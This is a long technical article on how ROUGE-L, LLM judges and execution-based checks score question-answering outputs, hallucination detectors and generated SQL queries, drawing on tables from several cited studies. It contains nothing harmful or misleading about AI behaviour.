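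The paper contradicts itself on this point. Its abstract correctly describes high recall and very low precision, but its discussion of the human labels describes high precision and many missed hallucinations. The published table supports the abstract, and so does the length limit, which would lower precision by rejecting long correct answers.

The figure of 0.142 also makes ROUGE-L look worse than it would on a random sample. The researchers chose the 200 answers to include cases where ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so they could study how ROUGE-L fails. The appendix describes all 200 as conflicts, but the counts imply that the two methods agreed on at least 70.

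Conflicts were common in the full data, however. This table shows the share of answers that each method marked correct, in per cent, when the prompt had no worked examples and when it had five:

| Questions and model | No examples: ROUGE-L | No examples: judge | Five examples: ROUGE-L | Five examples: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, Llama | 24.2 | 43.2 | 28.1 | 29.2 |
| NQ-Open, Mistral | 7.8 | 39.0 | 20.9 | 35.8 |
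| SQuAD, Llama | 20.2 | 25.0 | 22.0 | 18.3 |
| SQuAD, Mistral | 5.8 | 25.3 | 16.0 | 22.6 |
| TriviaQA, Llama | 58.8 | 71.1 | 63.7 | 69.4 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral | 29.0 | 64.8 | 53.8 | 69.7 |

On the Google questions without examples, Llama appears three times as accurate as Mistral when measured by ROUGE-L, but their scores from the judge are four points apart. Much of the gap in ROUGE-L scores comes from a difference in style, because Mistral often didn't follow the instruction to be brief.

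Worked examples brought the two methods closer together in nearly every row, because they taught the models to answer in the short format of the references. They also made Llama refuse more of the Google questions, 692 compared with 139 without examples. That probably explains why the judge's figure for Llama fell from 43.2 to 29.2.

### Re-scoring the hallucination detectors

Bad labels also distort research that builds on them. A hallucination detector should give false answers higher scores than true ones. Researchers usually evaluate detectors by AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random right one, where 0.5 is guessing. If they use ROUGE-L to label answers as right or wrong, a detector can get a high AUROC by predicting ROUGE-L's mistakes.

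*The Illusion of Progress* reports AUROC for six detectors under both sets of labels. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. Length-normalised entropy measures how uncertain the wording is across several sampled answers, and semantic entropy is the measure from Kuhn and colleagues. EigenScore, eRank and LogDet measure how widely the model's internal states are spread. The last row of the table is just the length of the answer, not a real detector. All figures are for prompts without examples, and the Llama columns are averages over the three question sets.

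| Detector | Mistral, NQ-Open: ROUGE-L labels | Mistral, NQ-Open: judge labels | Llama, average: ROUGE-L labels | Llama, average: judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | 0.547 | 0.617 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.763 | 0.686 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.765 | 0.638 |
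| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 | 0.545 | 0.520 |
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.790 | 0.643 |

The detectors rank differently depending on which labels are used. With Mistral on the Google questions, eRank is the best of the six and semantic entropy is fourth by ROUGE-L's labels, but semantic entropy is first by the judge's labels. The researchers, who had adapted eRank as a detector themselves, present it as an example of how ROUGE-L can mislead people developing a method.

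The paper's headline figure is a performance drop of up to 45.9%, for perplexity in the first two columns. AUROC falls there from 0.852 to 0.584, and the paper divides the difference of 0.268 by the lower figure. Dividing by the starting value, as most readers would expect, gives 31%. It may be better to say that perplexity's margin over guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5, shrank by about three-quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

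That was the largest drop among the six detectors. On Llama's answers, three of them did slightly or clearly better with the judge's labels than with ROUGE-L's. The claim that ROUGE-L inflates detectors' scores is therefore well supported for Mistral, whose answers were long, but much less so for Llama.

### Length as a detector

When ROUGE-L labeled Mistral's answers to the Google questions, counting the words in each answer beat all six detectors, with an AUROC of 0.934. The length limit makes this almost inevitable. Nearly all of Mistral's long answers failed the 0.3 cut-off, and the paper reports that answers of more than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) consistently failed. An answer of 100 words could pass only if its reference had at least 18 words.

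Several detectors also partly measure answer length. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.826 for Llama and 0.894 for Mistral, and eRank's was 0.763 and 0.803. The measured performance of these detectors fell more than that of semantic entropy when the judge's labels replaced ROUGE-L's.

By the judge's labels, wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones, perhaps because a model that starts with an error goes on to elaborate it. With five examples in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral. The paper concludes that such simple measures rival complex detectors. Average length did beat EigenScore (0.694) and length-normalised entropy (0.659) for Mistral, but both beat it for Llama. Semantic entropy beat it for both models, with 0.773 for Llama and 0.732 for Mistral.

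The researchers also tested the effect of length alone by repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers once, twice or four times. AUROC on the Google questions rose from 0.852 to 0.935, 0.955 and 0.964, and the other two question sets showed the same pattern. The paper doesn't name the detector behind these numbers, so the size of the effect is hard to interpret. AUROC probably rose because repetition causes more correct answers to be labeled wrong, which makes the labels easier to predict from length. A correct answer three times as long as its reference can score 0.5, but after one repetition it is six times as long and must fail.

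### Where ROUGE-L holds up

The same paper contains good evidence for ROUGE-L as a ranking of answers. The researchers compared it with four other automatic metrics, taking the judge's labels as the standard. Here AUROC is the chance that a metric scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, averaged over the three question sets, without examples in the prompt:

| Metric | Llama | Mistral |
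|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.878 | 0.825 |
| UniEval (factual version) | 0.830 | 0.706 |
| SummaC, which checks whether one text implies another | 0.782 | 0.778 |
| BERTScore | 0.769 | 0.730 |
| BLEU | 0.624 | 0.682 |

ROUGE came first for both models. With five examples in the prompt, it reached 0.921 and 0.878, and only UniEval on Llama's answers did better, at 0.933. Metrics meant to capture meaning mostly did worse than word overlap. One reason may be that *23 episodes* and *24 episodes* are also close in meaning, so a similarity score doesn't separate them either.

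These results are consistent with ROUGE-L's poor performance on the 200 answers because AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off. ROUGE-L scored right answers above wrong ones fairly often, but 0.3 was a bad cut-off for a model that writes long answers. A team that keeps ROUGE-L should therefore set the cut-off using a human-labeled sample of its own model's answers, and reset it whenever the model or the prompt changes.

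Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) came to a similar view of short answers in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. For each dataset, one of the researchers compared pairs of model outputs without seeing any metric's scores, until there were 50 pairs with a clear preference. They measured agreement with Somers' D, which is the share of these pairs that a metric puts in the same order as the researcher, minus the share that it reverses.

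| Dataset | ROUGE-L | LLM judge | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (short science answers) | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| XSum (summaries) | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.00 |

ROUGE-L did about as well as the LLM judge on short answers, and Stacey and colleagues consider it appropriate there. The test used one rater and 50 pairs, so the intervals are wide (0.72 to 0.96 for ROUGE-L on SciQ), and the researchers call it a sanity check. It also covers only the clearer cases, because they left out pairs where the rater had no preference, which were 81% of the pairs examined for SciQ.

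The choice of measure still affected the paper's main results, which concern probes, small models that read a language model's internal states and predict whether its answer is correct. One probe, trained on different kinds of tasks from the short-answer questions in the test, kept 47% of its normal performance when answers were graded with ROUGE-L and 71% when they were graded by an LLM judge. Two measures can therefore agree on most clear pairs but give different estimates of how well a method generalises.

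### Using a language model as the marker

An LLM judge can accept *elevation* where the reference has *relief*, a synonym pair from *The Illusion of Progress* that scores 0 on ROUGE-L. This is easier than rating coherence, because the judge can compare the answer with a reference and doesn't have to know the fact itself. The biases from the previous section still apply, but a preference for polished prose is less likely to matter when the answer is a date or a name.

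The clearest evidence outside ordinary trivia comes from questions about tables. In *The Power of Order*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that reordering a table's rows and columns can make language models answer wrongly. To choose a measure of correctness, they sampled 500 cases and averaged ten people's ratings of each answer. Gemini 2.5, used as a judge, had a Spearman correlation of about 0.85 with the human ratings, and ROUGE-L's correlation was clearly lower.

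In one example, the question asks which competition had the largest average attendance, and the reference answer is *State of Origin series*. After the table was reordered, the model copied out most of the rows and stopped without naming a competition as its answer. The reply scored 1.0 on ROUGE-L, but the judge gave it 0.1.

The wrong answer gets a perfect score because recall counts only the four matching words and ignores the rest of the reply. F1 would not have solved the problem. The model's correct reply to the original table gives about 50 words of reasoning before the answer, so its F1 is about 0.15, and under the 0.3 rule it fails along with the wrong one. Scoring a model that shows its reasoning requires either a grader that reads the whole reply or a step that extracts the final answer first, like the one that helped on short answers in the Arabic benchmark.

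Researchers set up LLM judges in different ways. *The Illusion of Progress* uses a prompt with worked examples and three labels, which separate refusals from errors. Dong and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 1 and left the table out of the prompt so that row order couldn't also affect the judge. McCabe and colleagues asked for a consistency rating from 0 to 100, adapting a method that counts ratings above 70 as correct. They had the judge put the number between fixed tags because some replies in earlier work had no machine-readable rating. For questions with several references, they compared the answer with each and kept the highest rating.

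Separate labels seem better than ratings for factual questions. A rating needs its own cut-off, which brings back some of the problems with the 0.3 cut-off, and a half-right score for a date has no clear meaning.

A judge's accuracy still depends on its reference. McCabe and colleagues built a small set of questions with many right answers, such as naming a piece of music by Beethoven (there are several hundred). If the reference is the Fifth Symphony, *Für Elise* is correct but inconsistent with it, so a judge told to check consistency with the reference will mark it wrong. The prompt for such questions should ask whether the answer is correct and give the reference as one example.

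Judges make errors on ordinary questions as well. People accepted 130 of the 200 labelled answers, and GPT-4o-mini seems to have rejected 24 of those 130, or 18%. It is a small model by late-2026 standards, and stronger ones may do better, but the share of right answers that a judge rejects is worth reporting and easy to measure on a few hundred labelled cases.

Another option is the two-way implication check that Kuhn and colleagues used to group answers, which runs on a much smaller model than a typical LLM judge. It tests whether the answer implies the reference, given the question, and whether the reference implies the answer. *The drug did reduce deaths* fails both tests. Requiring both would also reject a correct answer that adds a detail, such as the publisher of *Pride and Prejudice*, so the first test is usually enough for marking, although it accepts a correct answer with a false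 detail added.

### Combining overlap with a judge

Overlap scores take little compute and are enough to evaluate some answers, and a judge can assess the rest. In *Can LLMs Narrate Tabular Data?*, Singh, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe such a system, Combo-Eval, which they built at Oracle. They work on software that answers questions by fetching a table of results from a database and using a language model to put the table into sentences. Combo-Eval checks whether those sentences convey the table completely and accurately.

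People labelled 660 of these descriptions as correct or incorrect. Four language models had each written 165 of them, one for each question. The researchers used one model's descriptions to choose settings and tested on the other 495.

Combo-Eval first computes the description's ROUGE-1 recall, which ignores word order. It marks descriptions with very high scores as correct and those with very low scores as incorrect, and sends only the rest to the LLM judge. This cut calls to the judge by 61% with human-written references and by 24% without them, when the question and the table itself served as the reference.

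The researchers measured accuracy with macro F1, the average of the F1 for spotting correct descriptions and the F1 for spotting incorrect ones, on a 0–100 scale. This prevents a method from scoring well by calling nearly everything correct. With human-written references, the results were:

| Method | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 recall with one cut-off | 69.7 |
| LLM judge, average of 15 models | 79.9 |
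| Combo-Eval, average of the same 15 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1 nano alone | 75.7 |
| GPT-4.1 nano in Combo-Eval | 82.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B alone | 84.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B in Combo-Eval | 83.9 |

Small judges improved the most. Two of the strongest judges lost about a point, because overlap decided some cases that they would have judged better. The main benefit with a strong judge is therefore lower cost.

Singh and colleagues chose ROUGE-1, but ROUGE-L did almost as well in their comparison of single cut-offs, with a macro F1 of 69 to 70. The best cut-off for ROUGE-L F1 was 0.7. The median ROUGE-L F1 was 0.76 for correct descriptions and 0.48 for incorrect ones, so the 0.3 rule would have accepted most of the incorrect ones, the opposite of its error on Mistral's long answers.

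Overlap works fairly well on this task because a good description should repeat names and numbers from the table exactly. The most common error was also leaving something out, which lowers recall. In one case, the database returned the websites of three schools and the model gave only one. Even so, ROUGE-1 recall with a single cut-off caught only 47% of the incorrect descriptions.

ROUGE-1 recall was better at ranking the three models in the test. People accepted 65%, 75% and 78% of the models' descriptions, while 79%, 80% and 81% passed under ROUGE-1 recall. The order is the same, but ROUGE-1 recall overrates the weakest model by 14 points and shrinks the gap between first and last from 13 points to two.

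Adapting Combo-Eval to short factual answers would take more caution in marking very low scores incorrect and very high scores correct. *Elevation* scores 0 against *relief*, while the drug sentence without *not* scores 0.94. The safest shortcut is to accept answers that match the reference exactly, with minus signs and decimal points intact, and to send everything else to the judge.

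## Scoring SQL queries with ROUGE-L

SQL is the standard language for fetching data from databases, which store it in tables. A query names the columns to fetch, the tables that hold them and the conditions a row must meet. For example, `SELECT name FROM employees WHERE age > 30` lists the names of all employees over 30. Text-to-SQL systems write such queries from questions in ordinary language, so that people who don't know SQL can use a database. A test set for these systems usually pairs each question with a gold query, a correct query that serves as the reference.

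A single symbol can matter as much in a query as *not* does in a sentence about a drug trial. If `<` replaces `>`, the query above lists the wrong people. The obvious check is execution accuracy, which measures whether the generated query returns the same rows as the gold query when run. Some developers and researchers compare the wording of the two queries instead.

### Why people compare the wording

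ROUGE-L needs only the text of the two queries, not a database to run them on. Many real databases are private, and a test database needs enough varied rows for a wrong query to return something different from the right one. Zhan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Database-Free Text-to-SQL Evaluation*, point out that preparing such databases can be expensive, especially in large industrial applications.

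Overlap scores also give partial credit, while execution accuracy marks each query right or wrong. Right-or-wrong scores leave little to compare when nearly every query fails. In *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (2026), 94% of 4,842 generated queries score zero on strict execution accuracy, and 91% score zero on a more lenient version. In *Redefining text-to-SQL metrics by incorporating semantic and structural similarity*, Pinna, Perezhohin and colleagues write that a yes-or-no score treats a missing condition and a minor syntax slip as equally bad, so developers can't tell which faults to fix first.

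Partial credit is a reasonable goal, and a metric can give it without relying on wording. The official-statistics benchmark grades how well a query selects the right observations, and this measure gives some credit to 80% of the queries that fail the lenient test. Pinna and colleagues combine the similarity of the two result tables with a comparison of the queries by a language model trained on code.

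Useless queries can also get credit for their wording. *RAG Strategies for Natural Language-Based SQL Query and REST API Call Generation* (2026) tested a model without access to the database's schema, the list of its tables and columns. Its queries scored 58.5% on component match, which compares a query with the gold query clause by clause, but none ran successfully in a simulated execution because the model didn't have the table names. With the schema supplied through three versions of document search, the queries scored between 77.9% and 78.3% on component match. The version with the highest component match had the lowest share of queries that ran, but those differences are small enough to be chance.

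The value of partial credit also depends on who gets the query. A programmer can fix a query with one wrong city name in seconds. But much of the demand for text-to-SQL comes from people who don't know SQL, and they would get results for the wrong city.

### Published uses

Text-to-SQL researchers have several measures of their own. *Exploring the Landscape of Text-to-SQL with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes string match, which requires the two queries to be identical, as well as component match and execution accuracy. ROUGE-L appears alongside these in some papers and in developers' reports:

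- Kumar, Dibbu and colleagues (2024), in *BookSQL*, introduced a set of accounting questions and reported ROUGE-L next to execution accuracy for five systems.
- Bhetwal, Bastakoti and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Local LLMs for Natural-Language-to-SQL Querying in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing*, used ROUGE-L as one of seven measures for small models that run on a laptop.
- A developer's project report on Ready Tensor, a site for machine-learning projects, uses ROUGE-L and exact match to show how much a small model improved after training on SQL. It doesn't run any of the queries.

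*Text2Insight* (2024) tested several BLEU cut-offs and treated a score above 0.5 as a sign that a generated query matched the gold one. This uses a similarity score to judge correctness, much as the 0.3 rule does for answers to questions.

Some papers use ROUGE-L for the reverse task, in which a model describes a SQL query in words. *SQLBench* (2024), for example, compares the model's description with a reference question. Both texts are in ordinary language, so ROUGE-L has its usual problems with paraphrase but not the ones it has with SQL.

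### A wrong query at 0.93 and a right one at 0.59

Suppose someone asks for the names of all employees who work in Paris, and the gold query is:

`SELECT name FROM employees WHERE dept_id IN (SELECT id FROM departments WHERE city = 'Paris')`

The part in brackets finds the departments in Paris, and the rest lists the employees in those departments. Google's default tokeniser, which keeps only unaccented letters and digits, turns the query into 15 words: *select name from employees where dept id in select id from departments where city paris*.

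One system writes the reference query with `'Rome'` in place of `'Paris'`. It matches 14 of the 15 words, so its ROUGE-L F1 is 14/15, or 0.93, but every row it returns is for the wrong city.

Another system joins the two tables instead:

`SELECT e.name FROM departments d JOIN employees e ON e.dept_id = d.id WHERE d.city = 'Paris'`

This query has 19 words after tokenising, counting the table aliases *d* and *e* each time they occur. Ten words match in order (*select name from employees dept id id where city paris*), so F1 is 20/34, or 0.59. Yet the query returns the same names as the gold query if each department has a unique id. If two departments in Paris shared an id, the join would list their employees twice and the gold query would list them once. Whether ids are unique depends on how the database is set up, so you can't tell from the wording of the two queries either.

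A pass mark that accepts the join therefore also accepts the query about Rome. BLEU does even worse here. When the queries are split into words at spaces, the query about Rome has a BLEU of 0.93, well above the 0.5 in *Text2Insight*. The join shares no run of three words with the gold query, so its BLEU is 0 unless the software smooths the score.

### Errors that lower the score and errors that don't

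The default tokeniser deletes every comparison sign, so a filter for ages over 30 and a filter for ages under 30 become the same words and score 1.0 against each other. The table shows several changes to one gold query, `SELECT name FROM employees WHERE age > 30 AND city = 'Paris'`, which has ten words after tokenising:

| Change | Effect on the result | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|
| `age < 30` | Wrong: people under 30 | 1.00 |
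| `city != 'Paris'` | Wrong: everyone outside Paris | 1.00 |
| Last quotation mark missing | The query doesn't run | 1.00 |
| `OR` in place of `AND` | Wrong: too many people | 0.90 |
| City condition left out | Wrong: includes other cities | 0.82 |
| `30 < age` | None | 0.90 |
| Short name `e` for the table, used throughout | None | 0.83 |
| The two conditions in the other order | None | 0.70 |

The three errors with a perfect score differ from the gold query only in symbols, which ROUGE-L drops before comparing the text. Arithmetic signs are dropped too, so `price * quantity` matches `price + quantity`. Similarly, `LIKE 'A%'`, which finds names that begin with A, matches `LIKE '%A'`, which finds names that end with A. The condition `(a OR b) AND c` matches `a OR b AND c`, but the two can select different rows because SQL applies `AND` first when there are no brackets. ROUGE-L also drops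 names written in Chinese or Arabic, so a search for one city can score 1.0 against a search for another.

ROUGE-L falls when a query leaves out a clause, adds one, uses the wrong table or column, or stops halfway. But the size of the drop depends on how many words are involved, which has little to do with how serious the error is.

A tokeniser that keeps symbols exposes the errors that the default one hides. If each symbol counts as a word and each quoted string as one word, the query with `age < 30` scores 11/12, or 0.92. That is still higher than any of the three harmless rewrites in the table scores under the original tokeniser. In the example about Paris, the same change raises the wrong query's score to 0.94 and lowers the right one's to 0.49, because the join contains more symbols. A better tokeniser stops opposite filters from getting perfect scores, but it doesn't make ROUGE-L a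 test of correctness.

### Measurements on SQL

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of how well ROUGE-L separates correct SQL queries from incorrect ones. The closest evidence is in papers that report it beside a measure based on results. These are the averages that Kumar and colleagues reported on accounting questions:

| System | ROUGE-L | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with examples in the prompt | 0.90 | 67.2% |
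| SEDE | 0.83 | 44.3% |
| RESDSQL | 0.81 | 54.4% |
| UniSAr | 0.80 | 47.6% |
| DIN-SQL with GPT-4 | 0.68 | 7.6% |

ROUGE-L and execution accuracy agree on the best and worst of the five systems, and their Pearson correlation across all five is 0.96. ROUGE-L is much less useful for comparing the three systems in between. Their ROUGE-L scores are within 0.03 of one another while their execution accuracy differs by ten points, and SEDE comes second by ROUGE-L but fourth by execution accuracy. The two GPT-4 systems were scored on only a tenth of the test questions.

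ROUGE-L scores make the systems look much better than they are. DIN-SQL, which breaks a question into steps before writing the query, scored 0.68 even though more than nine in ten of its queries returned the wrong result.

The study of drug manufacturing shows how the style of the gold queries can affect a comparison. Bhetwal and colleagues asked models 60 questions about a synthetic database of production batches, equipment logs and cleaning records. They measured correctness by the overlap of the returned rows, dividing the number of rows that both queries return by the number that either returns. The two best models scored:

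| Measure | Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Overlap of returned rows | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Queries that passed validation | 88% | 93% |

Qwen's ROUGE-L score was higher, and the difference is statistically clear (p < 0.001). Qwen did worse on validation, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.53). One investigator wrote all 60 gold queries, so the higher ROUGE-L score may only mean that Qwen writes SQL more like that person does. Bhetwal and colleagues give this as their reason for using row overlap as the main measure of quality. By that measure, both models were far from ready for unsupervised use.

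### Measurements of similar metrics

The best test of overlap metrics on individual SQL queries is in *FuncEvalGMN* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper on evaluation without databases. The test includes two versions of BLEU but not ROUGE-L. Its dataset, Spider-Pair, is built from Spider, a standard text-to-SQL benchmark. Each item contains a gold query, another query and a label for whether the second one is correct. One test set has queries that language models wrote. The other comes from rewriting queries into equivalent forms, so it contains more correct queries that look different from the gold one.

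The researchers then calculated how well each metric separates correct queries from incorrect ones, as an AUC (also called AUROC). CrystalBLEU is a version of BLEU that ignores the most common word sequences in code, and CodeBLEU adds a comparison of the code's structure to BLEU. The last column is for pairs built from BIRD, a benchmark with more complex databases.

| Method | Spider-Pair, model-written | Spider-Pair, rewritten | BIRD |
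|---|---|---|---|
| CrystalBLEU | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 as a judge | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| FuncEvalGMN | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

CrystalBLEU performed close to chance on the rewritten queries. FuncEvalGMN, the researchers' own method, did much better because it compares what the queries do. It converts each query into a tree of the operations a database would carry out, such as filtering rows or joining tables. The conversion removes redundant clauses and reorders operations, so many differently worded queries end up with similar trees. A neural network then compares the two trees, along with links that show how data moves between the clauses. The method needs the database's schema but no rows. It also needs labelled training pairs, which came from the same kind of data as the Spider-Pair test sets, so its advantage could be smaller on an unfamiliar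 company's queries.

ROUGE-L might do somewhat better than the two BLEU variants, judging by results on other programming languages. Evtikhiev and Sokolov (2022), in *Out of the BLEU*, compared six metrics with programmers' ratings of Python code, and ROUGE-L was one of the two best. They deliberately left out SQL. On CoNaLa, a set of short Python solutions to questions from a programmers' forum, 16 programmers rated the output of five models from 0 to 4 for how helpful it was. ROUGE-L ranked the models in the same order as the programmers did. The programmers' ratings differed significantly between every pair of models, but BLEU, CodeBLEU and a third metric, RUBY, each showed no statistically significant difference between some of them.

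Five models give only ten pairs to compare, so the researchers made 80 artificial models by replacing between 1% and 30% of a real model's answers with better or worse ones. They then checked whether each metric ranked pairs of models the same way the programmers did. ROUGE-L's ranking differed from the programmers' on 10.7% of all pairs, compared with 18.0% for BLEU and 16.5% for CodeBLEU. When ROUGE-L put two models between 2 and 5 points apart on the 0–100 scale, its ranking was wrong about 12% of the time. For gaps of 5 to 10 points it was wrong about 4% of the time, and for larger gaps never. Evtikhiev and Sokolov recommend that researchers ignore gaps below 5 points on this dataset.

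Differences in average ROUGE-L also understate differences in quality, because even useless code shares many words with a good answer. Programmers gave the weakest model 8.7 out of 100 and the strongest 59.9, while the models' ROUGE-L scores were 36.5 and 56.5.

Results for single pieces of code are much worse. Tong and Zhang (2024), in *CodeJudge*, used tests to label generated code as correct or incorrect. Kendall's tau between those labels and ROUGE-L was 0.32 on introductory tasks in several languages, 0.12 on practical Python tasks that use many libraries, and 0.04 on competition problems. One likely reason for the decline is that harder problems have more possible solutions, so a correct program often looks very different from the reference.

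Their worked example, which resembles the one about Paris, is a task to sort the letters in each word of a sentence. A Python function that omits one step and therefore crashes has a ROUGE-L score of 0.91. A correct function written with a loop scores 0.43. A function that does nothing still scores 0.27 because it has the right name and argument.

The same contrast between ranking systems and judging single outputs probably holds for SQL.

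### Tracking training on queries of uniform style

The best argument for scoring SQL with ROUGE-L is that it can show whether a model is learning during training. If all the gold queries come from one source and follow the same conventions, a correct query will usually be close to the gold one, and large differences will usually be errors. Rudd and colleagues similarly say that BLEU may serve as a first-order metric for generated code and database queries, although it can't measure whether they work.

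Some evidence supports this. Evtikhiev and Sokolov also tested the metrics on code for cards in the game Hearthstone, nearly all of which has the same layout. In all 137 pairs of models whose ROUGE-L scores differed by 2 to 4 points, the programmers also rated the higher-scoring model better. On the more varied forum questions, a larger gap was needed. The Hearthstone evidence is limited because the researchers made all but two of the models by mixing the outputs of those two. Zhan and colleagues got a related result when they gave their neural network plain syntax trees, which keep the surface form of a query. The AUC was 0.91 on the model-written queries, which were similar in structure to the gold queries, and 0.58 on the rewritten ones.

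In the Ready Tensor project, the developer trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 78,000 examples, most of them short queries on a single table, and tested it on 500 others. ROUGE-L rose from 0.878 to 0.986, and exact match rose from 0 to 75.4%. The report's three examples suggest that these gains came from leaving out explanation rather than from writing much better SQL. In all three, the untrained model had already written a correct query but surrounded it with explanation.

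The report calls the first ROUGE-L score "deceptively high", and the score is too high to be an ordinary F1 if the examples are typical. For the question *How many high schoolers are there?*, the gold query has four words after tokenising and the untrained model's reply has 27. The reply contains all four, so recall is 1 but F1 is 8/31, or 0.26. The other two examples have F1 scores of 0.38 and 0.32. The developer probably reported recall, or extracted the query from each reply and scored only that.

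The score after training also doesn't show whether the queries that differ from the gold ones are correct. Exact matches score 1.0, so the other 24.6% must average about 0.94 for the overall average to be 0.986. One wrong word in a 12-word query, the average length in this dataset, lowers the score by 0.08, so the remaining queries differ from the gold ones by less than a word on average. The report attributes the gap to harmless variation, such as `!=` in place of `<>`, but a wrong city or column would lower the score just as little. The developer acknowledges that running the queries would be more meaningful.

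A rise in overlap can even accompany a fall in accuracy. Roy Chowdhury, Anvekar and colleagues (2026), in *FD-NL2SQL*, tested ways of prompting models to query a database of cancer trials. One of their measures scores the words that the generated and gold queries share in each main clause. Another is the share of queries that return exactly the same rows as the gold query. These are the results for four models, first with the question and schema alone and then with example queries added to the prompt:

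| Model | Shared words: no examples | Shared words: examples | Same rows: no examples | Same rows: examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 51.2 | 83.0 | 38.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 52.6 | 75.5 | 11.6% | 15.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 59.4 | 85.5 | 29.5% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 72.5 | 80.4 | 26.9% | 25.6% |

Overlap rose for every model, by 8 to 32 points, while the share of correct results rose for two and fell for two. The largest rise in overlap came with the largest fall in accuracy. The examples probably taught the models to write in the style of the gold queries, which is also part of what training does. When the researchers asked GPT-5 mini to reason step by step instead, overlap rose to 82.0 and the share of queries that returned the same rows as the gold queries fell to 10.3%.

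A developer who wants to use ROUGE-L during training can make it more informative by extracting the query from the reply before scoring, keeping the symbols in the tokeniser, and giving table aliases the same labels in both queries. Evtikhiev and Sokolov suggest a similar renaming for variables in Python. Exact match and the share of queries that a parser accepts take as little compute and are easier to interpret. The loss on held-out examples, which most training software records, also shows whether the model is still learning. In the Ready Tensor project, it fell from 0.532 to 0.431 and had almost stopped improving by the last few hundred steps.

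With those in place, ROUGE-L is mainly useful for noticing sudden problems. A sharp drop can be a sign that the model has started adding explanations or that a length limit is cutting queries short. When two versions of a model differ by only a point or two, the choice between them should depend on what their queries return.

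## Checking SQL queries by running them, by proof or with a model

Two SQL queries are equivalent if they return the same result on every possible database. No program can decide this for every pair of queries, so practical checks approximate it. The checks that need the least compute compare only the text. Others run both queries, search for a database on which the results differ, or use an LLM to judge whether the query answers the question.

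### Matching the text or the structure

Exact match accepts a generated query only if its text is the same as the gold query's, usually ignoring spacing and capitals. If the gold query is right, exact match never accepts a wrong query. But it can reject a correct one, such as a query that lists `city = 'Paris'` before `age > 30` when the gold query lists them in the other order. *Seq2SQL* (Zhong, Xiong and Socher, 2017) therefore reported both exact match and execution accuracy on WikiSQL, a set of about 80,000 questions about single tables. Its best model scored 48.3% on exact match and 59.4% on execution accuracy.

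Exact set match, for years the official measure of the Spider benchmark, splits both queries into clauses and compares the parts of each clause as an unordered set. Queries that list the same conditions in a different order therefore match, but a query with a different structure fails even if it gives the same answer. For example, if the gold query finds the weight of the heaviest dog with `MAX(weight)`, exact set match rejects a query that sorts the dogs from heaviest to lightest and returns only the first weight.

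Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, examined 21 systems and found that exact set match wrongly rejected 2.5% of queries on average and 8.1% in the worst case. The worst-hit system was 61% accurate, and exact set match ranked five less accurate systems above it. The problem grew once researchers began prompting LLMs not specially trained on Spider, because these models write SQL in more varied styles. Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi (2024), in *ETM*, found false negative rates of up to 28.9%.

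Exact set match also accepts wrong queries. Published Spider scores usually ignore constants, so a query about Rome matches a gold query about Paris. Ascoli and colleagues found that the scoring script also ignores the conditions that join tables, the number after `LIMIT` and most uses of `DISTINCT`, which removes duplicate rows.

Their replacement, Enhanced Tree Matching (ETM), parses each query into a tree and rewrites the tree into a standard form before comparing. Some rewriting rules depend on the schema, such as one that treats `IN (SELECT ...)` and a join as the same if the joined column is a primary key, whose values the database guarantees are unique. With that guarantee, ETM can recognise the two queries about employees in Paris as equivalent, although ROUGE-L gives the correct join only 0.59.

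ETM had a false positive rate of 0.3% and a false negative rate of 2.7%. But Ascoli and colleagues developed its rules by studying mistakes on the same kinds of model output, so the rates may be higher on new systems. A rule-based matcher also rejects any equivalent rewrite that its rules don't cover.

### Running both queries

Execution accuracy needs a database with data in it, and even then a wrong query may return the right rows by accident, especially when the table is small:

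| name | age | city |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 41 | Paris |
| Ben | 35 | Paris |
| Carla | 24 | Rome |

Suppose the question asks for employees over 30 in Paris. The gold query uses the condition `age > 30 AND city = 'Paris'` and returns Ana and Ben. So do four wrong queries, and each needs a different kind of row to expose it:

| Condition in the generated query | Result | A row that would expose the error |
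|---|---|---|
| `age > 30` | Ana, Ben | Dario, 52, Rome |
| `city = 'Paris'` | Ana, Ben | Emma, 28, Paris |
| `age > 30 OR city = 'Paris'` | Ana, Ben | Dario or Emma |
| `age >= 30 AND city = 'Paris'` | Ana, Ben | Farid, 30, Paris |

Scores also depend on how the results are compared. Gao, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *UNIQL* that BIRD-style scoring turns both results into unordered sets, so a list of employees passes even if it is in the wrong order or names each person three times. Their own scoring checks the order when the query specifies one and counts duplicates otherwise.

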